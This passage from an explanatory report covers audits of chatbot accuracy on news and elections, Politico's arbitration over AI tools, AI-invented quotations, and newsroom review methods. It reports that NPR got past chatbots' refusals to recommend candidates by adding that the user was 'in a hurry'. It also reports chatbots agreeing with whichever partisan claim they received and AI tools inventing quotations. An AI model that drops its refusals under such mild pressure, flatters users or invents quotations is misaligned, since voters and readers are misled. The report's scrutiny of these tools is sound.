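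The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025, and 271 of their journalists scored them without knowing which assistant had written each one. An issue counted as "significant" if it was serious enough to matter to the reader, such as an error that could materially mislead. The table shows the results for the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

| Criterion | What the journalists checked | Answers with a significant issue |
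|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Whether the cited sources support the claims | 31% |
| Accuracy | Whether the facts and direct quotations are right | 20% |
| Context | Whether a non-expert gets enough facts and viewpoints to understand the answer | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | Whether the reader can tell one from the other | 6% |
| Editorialisation | Whether the answer adds opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster | 6% of the answers that used its reports |

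Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind.

The 45% can include answers in which every fact was right, because an answer with no links counted as having a significant sourcing issue. This rule affected Gemini most. It had sourcing issues in 72% of its answers and issues of any kind in 76%, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%. Yet Gemini made the fewest serious factual errors outside quotations, in 14% of its answers, while the other three ranged from 16% to 20%. Gemini did worse with quotations, which had significant issues in a fifth of the answers that contained any.

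Political questions were among the hardest to answer. Excluding sourcing issues, the journalists found a significant issue in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, 46% of those about how he calculated his tariffs and 40% of those about whether Orbán is a dictator. They found one in 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup.

The broadcasters had a stake in the results because they compete with these assistants for audiences, and the report's foreword includes a call for more control over how AI companies use their work. Blind scoring and the project teams' checks of the evidence for every significant issue help limit bias. But some broadcasters probably scored more strictly than others, since the rate ranged from 26% to 67%. It was 53% at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, according to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study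 reveals* (2025).

The test was easier than everyday use in one respect. Many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI companies from their websites, but they lifted the blocks while they collected the answers.

### Opinions the sources did not contain

Two answers to the tariff question mix opinion with fact, and the reader cannot tell whose opinion it is. Copilot presented the White House's explanation of the calculation as fact, although several economists had refuted it. Perplexity wrote that Trump had used a "politically motivated formula" and cited two reports from the German broadcaster ZDF, neither of which described it that way. A slant towards one party would not explain both answers, because Copilot's helps Trump and Perplexity's hurts him.

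Sometimes the assistant attributed the opinion to the broadcaster itself. Gemini's answer about Orbán listed "critics, including SVT and other news sources", who believed he had undermined democratic institutions. SVT, the Swedish public broadcaster, had only reported such criticism. A Swedish viewer who supports Orbán might reasonably conclude from this answer that SVT had taken a side.

Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant issue with the quotation. ChatGPT said Volodymyr Zelensky had called Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the speaker in the cited article was his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. Gemini quoted a description of Orbán as Putin's "bridgehead in the EU" that was not in its source and seems to be invented.

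An answer can mislead by omitting context, even if it contains no false statement. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. The source had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, of which climate change had intensified 25, or 86%. Copilot cited an article about a Czech radio debate between two opposing views but reported only one of them.

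Outdated information caused many of the plain factual errors. ChatGPT still named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after Friedrich Merz had replaced him. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked who had won the legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 result instead of the result from the election a month earlier.

The assistants rarely expressed uncertainty. They declined to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions some broadcasters added.

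### Changes since the BBC's first test

The BBC can compare its results with those of a similar test it ran on its own in December 2024. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, a drop that is unlikely to be chance. Answers that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%, and those with too little context from 22% to 13%. Serious accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with samples of this size.

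The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones, so the assistants may have improved more than the results show. But the second round may also have been easier, because the broadcasters had to choose its questions further in advance and so included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study in 2026. Deutsche Welle wrote in its statement on the study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. When the EBU called for stronger AI governance in July 2026, coverage such as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the 2025 figures. Those figures describe old products. The ChatGPT answers came from GPT-4o,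 which OpenAI had already replaced as the default model when the report appeared.

### NewsBench

The company Forum AI tested newer models in a benchmark it launched in May 2026. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes collecting 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to 3,136 prompts on politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health and other subjects. AI judges scored every answer for factual accuracy, neutrality and source quality.

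About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error, and almost a quarter failed the neutrality check. The table shows how the chatbots differed.

| Chatbot | Answers with a factual error | Direction of neutrality failures, all prompts | Direction of neutrality failures, election prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | 16 to 1 towards the left | 92% left |
| Gemini | 25% | 5 to 1 towards the left | 90% left |
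| Claude | 41% | 13 to 1 towards the left | All left |
| Grok | 43% | 4 to 1 towards the right | 76% right |

Claude had the best average score for its sources but still made an error in four answers out of ten. In one answer, it credited two quotations about Democrats' use of social media to Raúl Grijalva, a congressman who had died months before. NPR had correctly credited them to Adelita Grijalva. A reader who checked only that the answer cited a reliable outlet would have missed the error.

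An answer failed on accuracy if it contained one wrong detail, even one as small as a share price that was off by a few dollars. Longer answers, like longer summaries, have more chances to fail. Some of the gap between ChatGPT and Claude could therefore come from length, but Forum AI's post does not give the length of each chatbot's answers.

The neutrality ratios are incomplete too, because Forum AI gives the direction of each chatbot's failures but not how often each one failed.

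A pair of prompts on voter ID laws, one stating that they protect democracy and the other that they threaten it, distinguished political slant from agreement with the user. ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it received. Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini passed by discussing each statement without endorsing either. A single pair of prompts can't show how often ChatGPT agrees with the user or Grok takes one side.

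Other failures came in answers to open questions. When asked about political corruption, ChatGPT wrote that it would not call anyone legally corrupt without a conviction, then offered a shortlist with Donald Trump as "the clearest top case".

About 15% of answers cited at least one news outlet controlled by a foreign state. For foreign policy questions, the figure was 35%. It was 51% for ChatGPT and 44% for Grok, which implies an average of about 22% for Claude and Gemini. Some of these citations are hard to justify as a way of reporting a government's position. For example, Claude cited the Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, on what form of government the United States has, and ChatGPT cited RT, a Russian state outlet, on why the American left criticises Trump.

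Commercial sources appeared in more than 45% of answers. Both Claude and Grok cited the blog of an online ammunition shop when asked about liberals' views on gun regulation. Better answers to the same question used polls from Pew and Gallup.

### Where the 90% comes from

NewsBench's most quoted figure is that 90% of answers about elections failed on at least one of accuracy, bias or choice of sources. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so at least 54% failed only on bias or choice of sources.

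NewsBench's overall rates are too low to produce the 90% total. The 36% error rate, the neutrality failure rate of just under 25% and the 15% rate for state-controlled sources add up to at most 76%, even if no answer had more than one fault. Either the election answers were much more biased or worse sourced than the rest, or the 90% includes other faults in sourcing. In either case, it would be a serious misreading to say that chatbots get 90% of election questions wrong.

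The results also depend on the AI judges. Forum AI recruited former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and others from both parties to define a good answer. According to Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*, the experts tested their criteria on real answers and revised them until the criteria gave consistent results. The company then tuned the judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time.

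With an agreement rate of 86%, the measured rates could still be off by several percentage points. Suppose the judges missed 14% of the answers with factual errors and wrongly flagged 14% of those without. A true error rate of 22% would then appear as 30%. The judges cannot have made mistakes at these rates when checking facts in ChatGPT's answers, because they would have flagged at least 14% of them and they flagged 9%. But a single agreement figure does not show which mistakes they made, or on which chatbot.

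Checking 12,542 answers by hand would cost too much, which is a good reason to use AI judges. Journalists in the European audit found that checking one answer could take several hours. Forum AI is independent of the companies it tested, but it has an interest in the result because its *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* presents Forum AI's judges as the solution to the problem that NewsBench measures.

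### Voting questions before the midterms

A wrong answer about a registration deadline can prevent someone from voting. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned Dewey Square Group to test how AI products answer voters' questions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the study so far includes 151,872 answers, covering 63 closely fought races. The seven products tested were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two features of Google's search engine, AI Overviews and AI Mode.

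NPR covered the results the day before the election in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in October's data were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could cause a voter to, for example, miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day. These rates cover only questions about how, when and where to vote, which are part of the 151,872.

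Readers' questions about politics and elections are hard for a chatbot because the answers depend on the place and the year. According to States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, US election deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places differ by state, county or even precinct, and change with each election. Even the right county's official website can give the wrong date if the page is from the last election.

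Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. The other four chatbots averaged about 7%, assuming every chatbot answered the same number of questions. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones, so voters who relied on them could have registered too late. Gardner also reports significant gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions.

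When the researchers asked about criticisms made by a candidate's opponents, the chatbots generally used less trustworthy sources. When asked who was winning a race, all of them commonly cited betting markets such as Polymarket. A price of 60 cents on such a market means bettors give a candidate roughly a 60% chance of winning, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for 60% of the vote.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used its API, which lets other companies' software send questions to the model. Innovating for the Public Good had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Even if Anthropic is right, the one-in-three rate matters to a newsroom that builds its own election tool on the API. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions.

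### Lists of candidates

NPR also ran its own small test of whether chatbots would tell people whom to vote for. It asked Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini about five kinds of New York race, from governor to state assembly, while posing as three voters: a liberal in Brooklyn who cared about abortion rights, a conservative in western New York who opposed gun regulation, and an independent in Brooklyn who worried about the cost of living.

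All five chatbots declined at first. NPR got past most refusals by adding that the user was "in a hurry". Within two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini had given lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative. Grok wrote that it could not and would not tell the user whom to vote for, then answered a follow-up with "a simple, quick list". The researchers at Innovating for the Public Good call these "leaky refusals".

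OpenAI objected that NPR had deliberately sought a particular response and that the test did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that Claude had written its two lists in response to the criteria in the prompts, and that the company had recently updated Claude's instructions for such requests. Anthropic also found requests for voting advice in only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude during one week in September.

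A larger test gives OpenAI's objection some support. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) reports that ChatGPT endorsed a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, whether or not it could draw on its memory of the user. This is compatible with NPR's result. For a voter who has already decided what matters, a list of candidates who oppose gun regulation is more like a printed voter guide than an endorsement.

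A list can still do harm if it leaves people out or relies on a campaign's own material, as when ChatGPT put one Michigan candidate first based on the Kalamazoo Beacon. The chatbots also served the three voters unequally. None gave the independent a list, perhaps because the parties divide more clearly over abortion and guns than over the cost of living. A tool that compares candidates should be able to tell her what each one proposes on rent or energy bills.

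Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying how AI answers about elections vary between users. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, they told Hsu that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The 90% figure for American elections and the 45% figure for European news don't show that chatbots are twice as bad on American elections, because the same answer can pass one audit and fail another. Suppose a reader asks whether the invented immigration bill has passed, and a chatbot correctly replies that the Senate approved it by 52 to 47 and the lower house has not voted yet. The table shows how four versions of that reply would probably fare.

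| Version of the answer | Scored by the EBU and BBC rules | Scored by the Forum AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a link to the Senate's record | No significant issue | Pass |
| Correct, with no link | Significant sourcing issue | Pass, unless a missing source counts as a poor one |
| Correct, with a link to an accurate report by a Chinese state news agency | No significant issue | Fail |
| Adds that the bill funds 3,100 border officers, when the figure is 3,000 | Minor inaccuracy | Fail |

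The voting-logistics audit would not have counted any of these answers, because the question is not about how to vote.

The questions differ as well. The broadcasters used popular searches rather than questions chosen to cause errors. NewsBench includes prompts that assert a partisan claim, which make it harder for a chatbot to stay neutral. The auditors also tested different products, sometimes a year or more apart, and used different judges. The Stanford audit used yet another measure, scoring multiple-choice answers as right or wrong.

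Comparisons between chatbots within one audit are more reliable, because each chatbot got the same questions and judges, but the results do not always hold in other audits. ChatGPT made fewer factual errors than Claude both in NewsBench and on voting logistics, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet did better than GPT-5 in the Stanford audit. A newsroom that wants to answer its readers' election questions should test products on those questions and record wrong facts, missing links and slant separately.

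### Whether the answers are getting better

States United Democracy Center, an American nonprofit, asked ChatGPT's free version and Google's search AI basic election questions in 2025 and again in 2026. In 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In 2026, none of their answers did, according to CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*.

Some of that improvement may come from changes to the test and the products. The first round covered six states and the second only three of them. Between the rounds, Google's search AI stopped writing summaries for election queries in private browsing mode and gave only links, which contain few claims that could be wrong.

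The answers were also often incomplete. When asked who was running in a primary for governor, ChatGPT left candidates out 88.9% of the time. Such a list misleads voters who don't know that names are missing, even if every name on it is correct. The researchers considered links to state election websites the most important measure of usefulness to voters, but fewer than 40% of answers included one.

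Chatbots still made many errors on harder tasks in the autumn of 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, recounts how the Washington Post had chatbots write 3,000 voter guides. Given an exact address, the chatbots failed to name a congressional district 48% of the time, and 22% of the districts they did name were wrong, so they found the right district in only about 41% of cases. ChatGPT's guide for a Missouri resident included a Senate race that was not taking place.

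The longer-term trend depends on how a test treats refusals. In 2024, expert testers judged about half of chatbots' election answers inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. NewsGuard regularly tests ten chatbots on false claims in the news. It found that they repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Over the same year, the share of prompts they did not answer fell from 31% to zero. If the categories do not overlap, replies that neither repeated the claim nor avoided the question also rose, from 51% to 65%, because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer.

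Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in July that a year earlier he would have advised voters to use an ordinary internet search instead of AI tools, but that the tools were becoming more accurate. He would prefer tools that draw on a verified database of candidates and their policies. He also thinks critics should consider what voters would do without a chatbot, since few will spend hours at the county clerk's office.

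## Checking AI drafts before publication

A newsroom that drafts with AI can have someone who knows the story check the text before publication. Politico, an American political news outlet, launched two AI products without that check, and its journalists took the company to arbitration. In later cases at other publishers, false statements reached readers even though someone was supposed to check the text.

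### Politico's live summaries

Politico's journalists belong to the PEN Guild, a union whose 2024 contract was among the first in the American media with enforceable rules on AI. Management had to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI tools that would materially affect people's jobs. MediaPost's *AI Fail* reprints another clause, which required any use of AI to assist with newsgathering to meet Politico's standards of journalistic ethics and "involve human oversight".

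In August 2024 Politico put live AI summaries of the Democratic National Convention on its homepage. Editorial staff had an hour's warning, according to reporting by technology journalist Brian Merchant in Techdirt's *Politico’s Rushed Adoption Of Half-Cooked ‘AI’ Continues To Go Terribly*. One post misspelled the name of Kamala Harris's mother. Politico took the post down without publishing a correction.

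Politico used the feature again that autumn for the vice-presidential debate between JD Vance and Tim Walz. Merchant reports that it reproduced Vance's words about "illegal immigrants", a term Politico's writers are not allowed to use. NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025) gives the banned phrase as "criminal migrants" and adds that a summary attributed political actions to the wrong people. If the feature left out the quotation marks, it presented a candidate's wording as Politico's own, an error an editor could have fixed in seconds.

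A summary leaves out most of a speech, and choosing what to keep is an editorial decision. Politico, however, initially argued that the summaries "were just transcripts" and so did not affect reporters' jobs, according to workers quoted in Reiber (2025), in *AI in Court*.

### The report builder

In March 2025 Politico launched a second tool, built with a company called Capitol AI. Subscribers to Politico Pro, its premium policy service, could ask a question and get a report of about 500 words based on Politico's archive. Each report had a headline and cited articles by Politico's journalists, but no editor read it before the subscriber received it.

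*Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025) reports that a staff member asked the AI tool what two invented groups, the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers," were lobbying Congress about. The tool replied that the basket weavers were worried about a data privacy proposal and that the plumbers supported the No Tax on Tips Act. Like the chatbots in the Stanford audit, it accepted a false premise, and it connected the invented groups to real legislation.

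Ordinary questions also produced errors. One report referred to the "potential overturning" of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights nationally until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Politico had broken the news that the court was about to overturn it. Ariel Wittenberg, a Politico reporter who chairs the union, asked about President Biden's oil policies and got a report that described only Trump's policies. It cited real Politico articles, so a subscriber might have blamed their authors for the mistake.

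Management described the tool as a beta test and compared it to a search engine for Politico's reporting. The product team corrected some of the errors, including the one about Roe. At the arbitration hearing in July 2025, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz conceded that he would not publish some of the reports as articles because their content did "not reflect reality". Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, quotes his defence that the tool was "outside the newsroom". Schatz argued that the newsroom's standards did not apply because product and engineering staff had built the tool and editorial staff did not review its output.

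This argument is circular, because the union was complaining about the lack of editorial review. The comparison with a search engine is better, and subscribers did see a warning that the information might be inaccurate. But a search engine would have returned a list of articles about oil policy, each with a date and an author, while the report builder generated new sentences and published them under Politico's name.

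### What the arbitrator decided

The arbitrator ruled for the union on November 26, 2025. He called material from the report builder "erroneous and even absurd", according to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*. He also wrote that AI, "as used in these instances", could not yet match the accuracy and reliability of human work.

The union's announcement, NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), summarises the arbitrator's other findings. According to the union, he found that Politico had given neither the required notice nor a chance to bargain, had published the live summaries without human editing, and had left errors in them uncorrected. This is the winning side's summary, but in the statement reprinted in Ponsford's *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring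 errors’* (2025), Politico's leaders did not dispute it and said they respected the decision.

MediaPost instead describes the live summaries feature as under editorial control but so fast that editors could barely keep up. Both accounts could be true if editors saw the text only after it was on the homepage.

The arbitrator was deciding whether Politico had broken a contract, so he did not need to measure how often the tools made mistakes. His phrase "as used in these instances" also limits the ruling to tools that ran without proper oversight. The ruling is therefore not evidence that an AI summary would fail if an editor checked it first.

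In 2026 Politico agreed to shut down the report builder and not to revive the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that journalists at CBS and the Vermont news site VTDigger have also won contracts with limits on AI. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, has resisted putting guarantees in a multiyear contract because it thinks it is too soon to know how the tools will develop.

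### Invented quotations from an advocate of human oversight

Peter Vandermeersch edited two leading newspapers, De Standaard in Brussels and NRC in Amsterdam, before running the Irish business of the publisher Mediahuis. In 2025 he became the company's "Journalism and Society" fellow and started a newsletter in which he repeatedly urged journalists to verify what they publish.

In March 2026 NRC reported that 15 of Peter Vandermeersch's 53 posts contained quotations that were missing from the publications he cited. Seven of the people he quoted confirmed that they had not made the statements in those publications and could not remember making them anywhere else. The Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph took down the posts they had republished, according to The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026).

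One invented quotation had Emily Bell, a Columbia University professor, calling "immersive understanding" the next frontier of journalism. When NRC asked whether she had said this, she replied, "I certainly hope not, because it makes me sound like an idiot".

In *I am admitting my mistake* (2026), Vandermeersch wrote that he had used ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google tool to summarise reports, then worked from the summaries, and that he should have presented the words he quoted as paraphrases. Bell rejects this explanation in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). Vandermeersch had quoted eight people as contributors to a CJR issue on the future of journalism, but none of them appeared in it, so there was nothing to paraphrase.

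The Irish Times asks whether the tools invented the direct quotations or whether Vandermeersch put quotation marks around a tool's summary of someone's views, which would be a further breach of journalistic standards. Either way, he would have found the problem by searching the original report for the quoted words.

Mediahuis already required its journalists to verify information, make sure direct quotations were the speaker's actual words, and correct mistakes promptly and openly. Vandermeersch broke the last rule too. He discovered in 2025 that two articles contained AI-generated quotations but did not correct them, according to Desmarais in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*. Mediahuis suspended him from the fellowship.

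The New York Times made a similar mistake in a 2026 article about Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister. It attributed a remark to the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. *Erroneous AI* (Setty, 2026) reports that the remark was an AI-generated summary of his views, which the tool had presented as a quotation. Even if the summary was fair, Poilievre had not said it, and opponents hold politicians to their exact words.

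In *Once one of the most influential people in Irish media* (2026), an Irish Times columnist concludes that newsrooms cannot use AI responsibly and should not use it. Vandermeersch's case does not support so broad a conclusion, because comparing each quotation with its source would have exposed the false ones. But Vandermeersch knew the risk as well as anyone in the industry, so newsrooms should not rely on their journalists' awareness of it.

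### Deciding what the model may do

An editor should decide which tasks a model may do before anyone uses it on a story. In CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), newsroom leaders describe a range of rules. Axios does not create text with generative AI but lets it suggest a stronger headline, which a reporter should then edit. Bloomberg News tells its journalists not to use AI to write or edit a story from scratch. According to CJR, most newsrooms with AI policies ban generative AI for writing.

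A ban on AI writing would miss errors like Vandermeersch's false quotations, which came from AI summaries he used as research. Bans are also hard to enforce. In November 2026 the Belgian newspaper Le Soir parted with a journalist who had allegedly used AI without authorisation in "dozens" of articles (van den Broeck, 2026, *Le Soir betrapt journalist op ongeoorloofd gebruik van AI*).

If the newsroom allows AI drafting, it can restrict the model to a fixed set of documents and require it to cite a supporting passage for each sentence. For the Senate bill, the set would include the bill's text, the voting record, the budget office's report and the interview transcripts. This set is narrower than a list of approved sources, because the model may use only what the reporter has already collected for the story.

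Restricting a model's sources does not prevent it from combining them wrongly. McClatchy, an American newspaper group, uses a "Content Scaling Agent" to turn its reporters' articles into versions for different audiences. McClatchy tells journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee used it for an article about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, who was in Congress or had recently resigned. One sentence in the article conflated the experiences of different women. Politico's report builder was also limited to Politico's own archive.

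### Checking quotations and claims

The reviewer should compare every quotation with the recording, transcript or document it came from, since Mediahuis's rules require the speaker's actual words. Ordinary software can do part of this by searching the transcript for the exact words. The search will flag a quotation whose stance the model reversed, even if the model changed only one word. It will also flag harmless cuts and translations, so a person has to judge the results. That person should also check the speaker's name and the question the speaker was answering.

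Some companies are building tools that use a language model to check AI drafts. In the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Nieman Lab's Andrew Deck Has Been Tracking AI Use*, Deck, a reporter at the journalism publication Nieman Lab, describes tools that compare quotations with those in other news outlets. He worries that the checking model may itself invent things. A false quotation will also pass the comparison if another outlet has already printed it.

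The reviewer should split each factual sentence into its parts and open the source for each one. For example, in the sentence "The Senate voted 52 to 47 on Tuesday for a bill that the budget office says will give work permits to 1.1 million people," the reviewer should check the vote count, the day of the vote, and the budget office's estimate.

| Claim in the sentence | Source to open | Result |
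|---|---|---|
| The vote was 52 to 47 | Senate voting record | Correct |
| The vote was on Tuesday | Senate voting record | Correct |
| The 1.1 million figure is the budget office's | Budget office report | Correct |
| The bill will give 1.1 million people permits | Budget office report and the bill | Wrong: 1.1 million would qualify, but they must apply, and the bill is not yet law |

Someone checking only whether the sentence makes sense could easily miss the last error, because everything around it is right. A reviewer with little time should start by checking who said or did what. Wrong attribution was the most common error in the hand-checked browser summaries, and it also occurred in the Swalwell article and the report on Biden's oil policies.

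Bloomberg News makes every journalist responsible for every word they publish, but that rule doesn't include a method for checking those words. Automated fact-checking cannot yet replace the reviewer. Axios's standards team keeps testing whether its AI editing tool, Axiomizer, can check facts. The tool misses some errors and flags some correct statements as wrong, although Eileen O'Reilly, who leads Axios's work on standards and AI, told CJR that a good fact-checking tool was getting much closer.

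### Headline, order, labels and omissions

A draft can pass all these checks and still mislead, as the three opening sentences about the Senate vote did. The reviewer therefore needs to reread it for framing, starting with the headline alone. "Senate approves work permits for 1.1 million" would lead many people to think the permits were available.

The reviewer can then write down the first three facts in the draft and ask why they come first. Listing the facts the story needs before opening the draft helps the reviewer catch omissions, since someone who has just read a smooth article may accept its selection of facts. The list for this story would include the $2,000 fine, the ten-year rule, the border officers, the narrow margin and the lower house.

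House style guides already have rules on labels, such as the Associated Press's 2013 entry on immigration. A simple search for banned terms would have found "illegal immigrants" in Politico's debate summary. Rules about what to include are necessarily less precise. Ofcom's draft code for the BBC requires an appropriately wide range of significant views, and checking for that takes an editor rather than a word search.

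Law360, a legal news service, introduced an AI tool in 2025 to check articles for bias, and its union objected. A tool's report of no bias would be weak evidence that an article is fair, because the models Kennedy and colleagues tested often labelled partisan articles as centrist.

### Reading the story with the parties swapped

An editor can apply the idea behind paired prompts to a finished draft by swapping the parties' names and roles, then checking whether the wording still seems fair.

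| Draft | With the parties swapped | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Opposition senators seized on the bill's cost" | "Government senators seized on the bill's cost" | If the editor would have written "questioned" for the government, use it for both |
| "Six opposition senators defied their leaders to back the bill" | "Six government senators defied their leaders to oppose the bill" | Keep "defied" if the leaders had told them how to vote |
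| "The government promised order at the border" | "The opposition claimed it would bring order to the border" | Use the same verb for both, unless one made a promise and the other did not |

In the third row, the editor rewrote the sentence in wording that felt natural for the other party, changing "promised" to "claimed." Replacing only the names would have hidden this difference.

This reading tests wording, so it won't find a missing fact. It also doesn't justify treating the parties alike when their conduct or the evidence differs. If only one party's senator made a false claim about voting rights, the story should report that. The swapped version is deliberately false, so it should never go into the publishing system.

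None of the newsroom leaders CJR interviewed mentioned this step. Paired prompts have worked for testing models, but that does not show that the method helps editors. A newsroom could test this by adding slanted phrases to 20 old articles. Half its editors would use the swap, the other half would read each article twice, and the newsroom would compare how many of the added phrases each group found.

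### Approval and correction

One named person should approve the final version before it is published. Bloomberg News policy requires human oversight before anything is published, yet in 2025 the company's AI-generated "takeaways" introduced errors into at least three dozen article pages. According to *Bloomberg and the Bots* (Darcy, 2025), Bloomberg insisted that its journalists had "full control", but staff said they could not stop the tool from publishing errors. Being able to delete a summary after publication is a much weaker safeguard than having to approve it first.

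Reuters also reviews the tools themselves through its AI Governance Committee, which the editor-in-chief chairs. The committee meets monthly to test tools against the agency's standards before approving them. Jane Barrett, Reuters' head of product, told CJR that the agency always keeps a "kill switch". Being able to shut a tool off matters when it makes the same kind of mistake in many articles, because correcting each article would be too slow.

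If an error gets through, the correction should state both the error and the correct information. In the Senate example, it might read: "An earlier version said the bill will give work permits to 1.1 million people. The budget office estimates that 1.1 million would qualify to apply if it became law."

The Sacramento Bee removed the faulty sentence about Swalwell without a correction, which Setty says apparently violated McClatchy's policy. A McClatchy executive replied that the reporters had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor had changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. The New York Times instead explained publicly where the Poilievre quotation had come from. Though embarrassing, its note gave anyone who had repeated the quotation a reason to withdraw it.

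### How often reviewers miss errors

The reporters who reviewed the Swalwell article missed the error even though they had worked on the original story. Wired, an American technology magazine, published a freelance article fabricated entirely with AI tools, despite fact-checking and several rounds of editing. Press Gazette keeps a running list of such failures in *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026).

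These cases show that experienced reviewers can miss errors, but not how often, because drafts that editors correct before publication do not become news. CJR's interviews don't include figures on how often reviewers catch errors either, so newsrooms are adopting human review without good public evidence of how well it works on AI drafts.

The browser audit found that 2.5% of sentences were contradicted. At that rate, a ten-sentence summary has a 22% chance of containing at least one such error. If a reviewer catches a share *c* of these errors, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − 0.025(1 − *c*))^10.

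| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Summaries that still contain a contradiction |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 1% |

A newsroom that published 100 such summaries a week would therefore still publish about five with a contradiction if its reviewers caught 80% of these errors. A second reviewer who independently caught 80% of the remaining errors would reduce that to about one. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because an error that looks plausible to one reviewer is likely to look plausible to the next.

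A newsroom can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some in old drafts. The planted errors should resemble the ones models make, such as a quotation attributed to the wrong person or a "may" changed to "will". If a reviewer finds 15 of 20, the measured rate is 75%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. Repeating the test every few months would narrow that range and show whether reviewers become less careful as they get used to the AI tool.

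### The time that checking takes

McClatchy says its tool gives journalists more time for original reporting. Setty found that it also created work, because reporters must compare the tool's version with their own material and look for errors they would never have made. In the European broadcasters' audit, journalists sometimes needed several hours to check one chatbot answer.

If a short article contained ten factual claims and three quotations, and each took two minutes to check, the review would take 26 minutes. If a model saved 20 minutes of writing, the newsroom would lose six minutes overall. A careful newsroom would check a human draft too, but that usually takes less time because the reporter knows where each fact came from. Linking each sentence to its source reduces the difference, as does keeping the draft short.

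AI may save more time earlier in the reporting. Chalkbeat, an education news organisation, uses AI transcription to search school board meetings that its reporters cannot attend. It found a student in Michigan who had spoken about Trump's executive orders on transgender students, and a reporter then interviewed the student by phone. If the transcript had been wrong, the reporter would have found out during the call.

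## Effects on readers, disclosure and legal responsibility

Slanted AI text can change people's political views, at least for a short time, and telling them that AI wrote it seems to do little to prevent this. Most of the evidence comes from chatbot conversations and persuasive messages rather than news. Lawmakers have nevertheless concentrated on labels. A European Union (EU) rule in force since August 2026 requires labels on some AI-written text, and New York's legislature has passed a bill that would require them on some news.

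### Conversations with a slanted chatbot

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 299 American Democrats and Republicans discussed politics with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version with liberal instructions, conservative instructions or neither, and did not tell participants that the chatbot might be slanted.

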